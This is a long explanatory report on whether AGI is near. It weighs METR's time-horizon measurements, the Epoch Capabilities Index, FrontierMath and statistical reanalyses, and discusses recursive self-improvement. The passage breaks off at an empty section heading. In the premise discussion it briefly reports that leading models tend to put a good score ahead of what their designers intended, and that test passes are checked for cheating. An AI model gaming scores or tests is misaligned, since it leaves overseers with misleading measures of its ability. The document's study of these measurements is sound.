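# Is AGI near? Whether the capability trends hold up under reliability requirements and contamination checks

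## The argument from capability trends to near-term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Some people who build and study AI systems expect it within a few years, others expect it decades from now, and a few think the present kind of system will never achieve it. Those who expect it soon rely heavily on measurements showing that test scores are rising to the maximum and that AI systems can complete increasingly long software tasks on their own. Inferring a date from these measurements takes several further steps, and people dispute each one.

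### What the charts show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with a point for each right answer. It lets researchers compare models that exist at the same time. It is much less useful for tracking progress over years, because if a test is easy enough for an early model to score any points, a later model will get almost every question right, and the test can't measure further improvement. Second Thoughts' 2025 newsletter essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates the difficulty with GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that writes complex programs. Nobody had built a single test that could measure both.

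Test scores also suit agents badly. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser, and a useful measure would show how much work it can do before it goes wrong. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed a measure in 2025 that addresses both problems. Its researchers collected software tasks ranging from a second's work to a working day or more, and defined each task's length as the time a skilled person needed to do it. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with success nearly certain on the shortest tasks and rarer on longer ones. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A 50% horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks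 that take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself runs.

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds by this measure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years later, one of about 50 minutes. That is a factor of 1,500, or between ten and eleven doublings, which works out at one doubling every seven months or so. On an ordinary chart the early models would all lie flat along the bottom. METR therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps upwards stand for equal multiplications: one minute, two, four and eight sit at equal distances. A straight line on such a chart means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and that is what exponential growth is. In symbols, if H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

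H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The second form is the equation of a straight line. Its height depends on H₀ and its slope on d.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told a New York Times reporter in 2026, for an article that The Indian Express republished, that her team had not expected such a straight line, and that she wasn't sure how long it would continue. (If anything it has bent upwards: the same article puts the more recent doubling time at three to four months.)

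### Five premises

People who argue from this line to AGI seldom write out the steps. Written out, they come to five:

1. Measured ability grows exponentially.
2. The scores reflect ability, and not leaked answers or cheating.
3. The growth holds at the success rates that real work requires.
4. The growth carries over from test tasks to the work that makes intelligence general.
5. The growth continues until the threshold.

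Premise 1 assumes that the vertical axis measures something. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis deny this in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). How long a person takes to count the words in a passage depends on the passage, and how long they take to answer a question depends on what they know. Marcus and Davis argue that one reasonable collection of such tasks might put GPT-4's 50% mark at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes. This 40-fold spread is a fair objection to any single reading, but it weakens the trend less, since a collection that makes GPT-4 look good will probably do the same for its successors.

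The worry behind premise 2 is that a model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The answers may have been in its training data (contamination), or it may have fooled the scoring program (cheating). Marcus and Davis themselves point out that METR keeps most of its problems unpublished, which makes leaks less likely. Cheating is harder to rule out. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) lists among the year's findings that leading models tend to put a good score ahead of what their designers wanted.

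Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, noted in 2025 that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the longest time horizon of any model at the time from about an hour to about 15 minutes, and that many real tasks require 95% or more. METR's human testers also failed about half of the hour-long tasks, but their pay gave them a reason to give up early, so their success rate isn't directly comparable with the models'.

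The most common objection is to premise 4, the step from test tasks to everything else. METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and a program can mark them. Epoch AI uses an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu to show how much the forecast depends on the choice of subject. If someone had drawn the chart for chess, computers of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days, and the forecast for everything else would have been absurd. Epoch AI's other example is email. Models write a passable email faster than any person, yet people still write their own, because even an email that takes a few minutes depends on months of context. The model doesn't know whether its user wants the job on offer, what the two correspondents agreed over lunch, or which afternoons are free.

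Premise 5 can fail if whatever drives the growth runs out. Recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which critics cited by Mother Jones say may not continue. The endpoint of the trend is also uncertain, because nobody knows how long a horizon the threshold requires. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects early dates, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon needed from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by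 about half a year.

### Which threshold?

How far the capability trends must continue to reach AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and the definitions in use differ widely. Among the looser ones, Second Thoughts defines AGI as AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, and the New York Times reporter in The Indian Express describes machines that can do most of what a skilled person can.

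The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, uses a much stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that replaced two thirds of remote workers but was a mediocre negotiator would meet the newsletter's definition of AGI but fail the Institute's, perhaps for many years, because falling short in a single occupation disqualifies it.

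Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "powerful AI" instead. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to use a computer in every way that a remote worker can and to carry out tasks of hours, days or weeks independently. It would also run in millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition requires greater ability than the Institute's but less breadth, since it covers "most" fields rather than "every" occupation. The other definitions don't specify a number of copies. A system could meet Amodei's definition before the Institute's or the reverse, so forecasts for the two can give different dates without contradicting each other.

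### Automating AI research as a shortcut

A trend in software tasks could most directly forecast the automation of software work, which is not AGI on any of these definitions. The AI Futures Project separates the stages. Kokotajlo and colleagues define an Automated Coder as arriving when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone roughly at the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Their nearest equivalent of AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

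The early stages should lead to the last one through a feedback loop. Companies improve their models by writing code, running experiments and judging which ideas to try. If AI does that work, the next model comes sooner and does the work better, and the one after that comes sooner still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call its runaway form an intelligence explosion. In an article by a New York Times reporter that ran in The Indian Express, METR's president, Chris Painter, said the most likely route to such an explosion is through the full automation of AI research.

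With the loop, the argument needs only a weaker version of premise 4. Progress on software tests has to carry over to AI research, and the automated researchers are then supposed to work out how to train systems for law, management, medicine and other jobs. That is a much smaller leap, but it is still a leap, because research is much messier than the tests.

It also depends on what limits AI research. Experiments need chips, and writing code ten times as fast does not shorten a training run. Epoch AI considers this a crucial reason why some researchers expect later dates than those in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues make the related point that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making a company's employees 1.7 times as productive.

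### Who holds what

Amodei makes the simplest case for short timelines. He starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that these laws have more than a decade of evidence behind them and that powerful AI is likely if they hold for another year or two. In January 2026 he had hedged more, allowing that it might be considerably further out. By the autumn he thought progress had sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei sells AI, which is a reason to discount his claims somewhat, though asking for speed limits fits poorly with that commercial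 interest.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project went further in November 2026. Assuming nobody deliberately slows down, they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their biggest reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic's progress runs at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check that estimate because, according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI used a similar metric on its own models and found only a small increase.

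The people who make the measurements are harder to classify. Epoch AI accepted METR's doubling time as evidence of exponential improvement on software benchmarks, but rejected the popular reading that AI can do most things a person does in an hour. When a New York Times reporter whose article ran in The Indian Express asked METR's researchers for the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has since said in Mother Jones that some evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. This is compatible with her other remark in the article, that the debate needs far more and far better evidence.

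Among the critics, the technology writer Ramez Naam stays closest to the data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he does not dispute METR's competence and calls current systems impressive, but he argues that records of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, the problem affects even the one job that the feedback loop depends on.

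In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address premise 4 in economic terms. They argue that benchmark results are a weak guide to usefulness in a profession, and that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Much of this is about AI's impact, and someone could accept it and still expect AGI soon.

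Yann LeCun objects to the method. He left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how physical reality behaves, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents, a dead end. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, relays the calculation he uses to support this. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is right, but it counts bytes, not how much a child can learn from them, and most of what a child sees in one second it also saw in the second before. Developers also already train on more than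 text. If LeCun is nonetheless right, premise 5 fails and the line flattens somewhere short of the threshold, though his argument does not establish where.

### A lower level or a slower rate

Several of these objections could be entirely correct and still delay the forecasts by only a year or two. Suppose the horizon on real work is 8 times shorter than on the benchmark, and this ratio stays constant. Eight is three doublings, so with a doubling time of 4 months, real work reaches any given horizon 12 months after the benchmark does. In general, if the horizon is k times shorter and the doubling time is d, the delay is d × log₂ k, which grows slowly as k increases. Naam grants that under exponential growth even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings.

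A slower rate of improvement is a much more serious problem than a lower starting level. If the doubling time on real work were 8 months instead of 4, reaching any given level from today would take twice as long, so the delay would be greater for more distant levels. Second Thoughts raised this possibility in 2025 for work outside software, using the analogy that wind turbines get cheaper as production grows, but more slowly than transistors do. Work that AI does badly today may both start from a lower level and improve more slowly. A single comparison between a benchmark and a job can't show whether improvement is slower, however large the gap. That requires measurements of the same kind of work on at least two dates.

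## The measured trends: time horizons and benchmark scores

METR's chart measures how models since GPT-2 have performed on one kind of software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), computed by Epoch AI, is broader and combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Both show fast and fairly regular growth. The exact rate depends on which tasks, models and starting year are used, and people who quote a single doubling time usually leave out these details.

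### From tasks to a horizon

METR first needs tasks of very different lengths, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws them from three sets. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single steps of software work, most of which take a person a few seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and supplies most of the tasks that take minutes or hours. RE-Bench adds a few machine learning research problems, in which the aim is to make something, such as a small language model, run as well as possible.

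Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous fixes.

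METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits a multiplicative scale. For example, times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable times, which is mostly for the longest tasks. When it enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

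These people also start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert who already knew the project would need.

METR next tests the models on the same tasks. It places each model in a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands, and adjusts the harness on a small practice set. It then runs the model on the main set, usually six to eight times per task, with limits on time and the amount of text. After reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating, each run counts as a pass or a fail.

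The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's passes and fails is a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in human working time. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. If t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

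The formula is easier to use when rearranged into odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1, its odds of success are 2 to 1 on a one-hour task (a 67% chance) and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task (33%). If β is 2, the odds become 4 to 1 (80%) and 1 to 4 (20%). Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon but quite different 80% horizons.

For each model separately, METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, so a new model's results can't shift an old model's horizon. METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a margin of error, it repeats the fit on many random redraws of the families, tasks and attempts.

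Finally, METR fits an exponential trend, which is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, using only models that set a record when they came out. For the models released up to March 2025, it also tried linear growth and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted much better.

According to The Indian Express, METR gets its money mainly from private philanthropies, but the major AI companies whose models it tests give it free computing credits.

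### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the enlarged collection, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which had penalised large values of β and made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a curve that is too flat reaches 50% too far to the right. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of early models less.

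| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | before |
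| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 5–66 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart since May 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range | after |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

The estimates for individual models are much less reliable than the trend across models. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR raised that estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes later the same month.

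The last two rows have a worse problem. By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the models failed, and it needs enough of these to locate the point where success falls to half. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is huge because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper bound on its ability. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

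METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, weeks after its release. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The new point on the chart still set off a weekend of excitement on X about whether AI was "taking off", according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The entry supports the conclusion that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors at these tasks, but it can't show by how much.

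### Why the doubling times differ

METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months. By January 2026 people were quoting 89 days. It would be easy to conclude that progress had more than doubled its speed within a year, but METR's own figures show that most of the difference lies in the choice of starting date:

| Models released from | Original tasks | Tasks of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
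| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The upper right-hand figure borrows the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again. All the figures predate the March fix.)

On the original tasks alone, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. Adding the new tasks shortens it by only another 20 days. They steepen the trend by lowering the horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks produce a slightly different trend because they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

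Growth since 2024 is therefore faster than growth since 2019 on both sets of tasks, which is decent evidence of a real acceleration around 2024. It is much weaker evidence that growth sped up between the two publications.

Extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of window. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if the doubling time is 196 days, about 7-fold if it is 131 days, and about 17-fold if it is 89 days. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated growth of roughly tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

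### The update of November 2026

The slowdown had not appeared when METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models.

METR's new task set adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also says that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including OpenAI's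 GPT-6 Astra.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. This is slower than January's 89-day figure and faster than the 131-day figure. Changing the tasks or the starting year can easily shift the doubling time by that much, so the comparison doesn't show a slowdown or a speed-up.

The January figures allow a better test, because METR calculated them before GPT-6 Astra came out. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra 210 days later. Over that time, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predict horizons of about 25, 36 and 62 hours. The prediction from models since 2023 comes closest to a working week of about 40 hours, and the old seven-month trend looks too slow. The trend since 2023 could have missed by a wide margin and didn't, although the test is rough because the starting value is uncertain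 and the tasks changed in between.

Raising the ceiling, however, makes the scale depend more on estimates of how long tasks take people. METR can hire several experts for an afternoon each and average their times, but it is harder to hire several for a month each, with no guarantee that any of them will finish. A scale that includes month-long tasks therefore has to rely on estimates. In January, METR was already estimating the lengths of 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

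### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI doesn't need human working times at all. Epoch AI takes the published scores of many models on many benchmarks. No model has taken every test, and the oldest and newest models may have none in common, but enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests to link them all. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows another logistic curve:

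score = σ(a(C − D)).

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, but Epoch AI has to infer D from the models' scores. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a test, the fit assigns the test a high D. The ECI therefore has no natural unit, and a point has meaning only relative to other models on the scale.

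*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company measures how much AI speeds up its research. The article reports that Epoch AI finds growth of 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, growth has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

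Linear growth in Epoch AI's scores is compatible with exponential growth in METR's time horizons, because C has the same place in Epoch AI's formula as log h has in METR's. If the two measures move together, a constant number of points a year corresponds to a constant number of doublings a year. At 14 to 16 points a year and one doubling every 3.6 months, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to between four and five points.

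The two measures do differ on individual models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus notes that Mythos Preview, whose result on METR's chart drew so much attention, was not far off trend on the ECI. He considers the ECI the broader measure and sees no evidence that the model was an important step towards general superintelligence. This is a convincing argument against reading too much into one point at the edge of METR's range, but it leaves open whether the whole trend has become steeper.

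Unreleased models affect the answer to that question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the trend can't be read as one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models. He grants that public models alone allow that reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added the internal models to the chart. Anthropic's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was 1.7.

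OpenAI's 16.4 points are only about 17% above Epoch AI's 14, but this much smaller apparent acceleration is partly due to overlap between the two periods. Epoch AI's begins in late 2024 and includes most of the months that OpenAI's covers, so any recent acceleration also raises the baseline. Anthropic compares the recent period with an earlier one, which shows a change more clearly but is reliable only if the earlier period was normal. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, and that an index of easily verified tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

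That second warning applies to every version of the ECI. Combining many benchmarks helps against faults that only a few of them have. If the answers to one test leak, its scores rise out of line with the others, and the fit can attribute much of the rise to a peculiarity of that test. If the answers to most of the tests leak, or if developers train their models for the whole family of tests, C rises and readers can't identify the cause from the index.

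The same goes for the choice of tasks. Naam argues that benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut problems, even within computer science, because answers must be scored mechanically. METR's original tasks share this bias, so the agreement between its chart and the ECI is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods would be. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met her standard for an employee.

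### How fast a hard benchmark fills up

The ECI also needs a steady supply of harder tests. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult original mathematics problems, shows how quickly models can saturate one. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

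The two scores refer to different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems. With a wrong answer key, right answers get marked wrong, so the models of 2025 may have been better than 5% suggests. Those errors can't account for most of the rise, though. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved all the faulty ones, it would have solved only about half of the tier.

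Such a leap in 14 months can come from steady progress as well as from a sudden acceleration. In the formula behind the ECI, a model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, and further gains barely change its score. As its capability approaches the benchmark's difficulty, the same gains raise the score quickly, until it flattens again near the top. At 97.6%, only one of the 43 problems remained unsolved, and GPT-6 Astra later solved it.

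## How far the trend depends on the tasks and the statistics

It is harder to notice that models are running out of tasks on METR's chart than on FrontierMath, where the score stops near 100%. On METR's chart, the newest horizons keep rising while fewer and fewer tasks determine them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Several people, some of them at METR, have since reanalysed the data under other assumptions.

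### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original collection took a person between one and four hours, and the record horizon was in this range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it solved none of the handful of tasks between two and four hours. Most of those were cybersecurity puzzles, so a weakness in cybersecurity may have been mistaken for a limit on the length of task the model could complete.

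In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. That is an improvement, but only 5 of the 31 tasks had measured human times, partly because of the cost. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, since it pays at least $50 an hour.

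Running the models more often can't make up for having too few different tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all passed or all failed for 83% of the pairings of model and task, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Usually a model either can do a task or can't, so the eighth attempt adds little information to the first.

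METR's November 2026 task set fixes at most half of this problem. It again includes tasks hard enough for strong models to fail, but Newsroom America describes the new tasks' lengths as estimates, so the share of long tasks with measured times is probably no higher than before.

### Noise in the human times

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry studied how accurate the task lengths are. He looked at how much people's times varied on the same task, and compared METR's estimates with later timings where both existed. He found that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. So a task that METR estimates at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32, and about one such task in five falls outside that range.

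Averaging several people's times gives a better estimate of a task's length, but most of the long tasks have no timings to average. By Barry's figures, the mean of four people's times should usually fall within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length.

Random errors in the time labels roughly cancel out in the middle of the scale, but not at the top. Suppose a collection has many tasks that really take 8 hours and hardly any that take 20. A few of the 8-hour tasks will be mislabeled as 20-hour tasks, and there are too few real 20-hour tasks for the opposite error to balance them. The tasks with the longest labels are therefore shorter, on average, than their labels, and a model that solves them gets credit for solving longer tasks than it did. The effect is small for models that fail most long tasks.

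Barry tried two corrections. The first, a crude one, capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. The second was SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). Because the noise already in the data can't be removed, Barry added more in increasing amounts, recorded how the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

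Overall, he estimates a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, but he can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The method extrapolates to a situation that nobody has observed, and its results vary a lot. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Because it mainly lowers the newest points, it makes recent growth look slower, but the effect is modest. Lowering a horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes about two thirds of a doubling, or two and a half months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

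### Other curves through the same results

Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, METR would still have to choose a curve to fit to the results. Its logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds. Those failures would be nearly impossible under a steep curve, so they make the whole fitted curve flatter. This inflates a strong model's horizon in the same way as the mistake METR corrected in March.

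Barry showed this by taking Claude Opus 4.6's results and changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A strictly better performance got a lower score, which is an awkward property for a measure of ability.

Barry then fitted eleven alternatives. Some kept the logistic curve but gave all models the same slope, or capped success at 99.5%. Others used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, or averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. The reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive. They tend to raise the 80% horizons, which matters for work that has to be reliable. To compare the curves, he hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted a model's results on it. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best.

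This 35% can't be added to the 30% for noise because the two corrections overlap. The curves that already give low horizons are less affected by noise. With the noise correction applied, the four formula-based curves Barry tried all put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, still inside METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

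### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart represent equal progress only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models.

They used item response theory, the family of methods from educational testing on which the ECI also rests, and which estimates ability and difficulty together. In their main model,

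log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ, with θ = f(log₂ t) + a deviation for the task and its family.

Here p is the chance of success, α is the AI model's ability and θ is the task's difficulty. The constant β is the same for all models. The function f converts human time t into the average difficulty of tasks of that length, and the deviation allows some half-hour tasks to be harder than others. METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve joined from several pieces, and required only that it never go down.

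The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR's typical half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than its typical two-minute task. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

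To check whether the bend was just fitting noise, they compared predictions on task families left out of the fit. Their curves were more accurate than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the gain comes from six models with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new horizons for some of these fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

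*BRIDGE* (2026) also fits an item response model, and finds that a straight line relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time in METR's data. The R² is 0.81, which means that human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. This is compatible with the flat stretch, because a line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong over part of it. METR's scale runs from one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers about four of them.

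The flat stretch has surprisingly little effect on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and when they plotted their rescaled ability scores α in place of time horizons, they almost exactly reproduced METR's chart (R² 0.996). The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons better than Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons did. The match is probably this close because a model's ability score depends on its results across all the tasks, so one odd stretch of the scale hardly affects it.

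METR's line thus seems to be a good record of ability on this collection, but the hours on its axis are less reliable, and forecasts use both. Extrapolating the line to a one-month horizon requires f to stay straight far beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should. If f flattens again beyond a day, a small gain in ability will raise the horizon from days to weeks. The horizon will stall if f steepens, even as ability keeps improving. The tasks METR added in November 2026 lie in this range.

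Outside METR's kind of task, how long a task takes humans can be a much poorer guide to whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time barely predicts success on questions about videos. In a note on the limits of the method, METR's Thomas Kwa says OpenAI found no relation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's success at it. This puzzles him, since price should roughly follow hours. He also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software, so a horizon measured on one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another.

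### The people who timed the tasks

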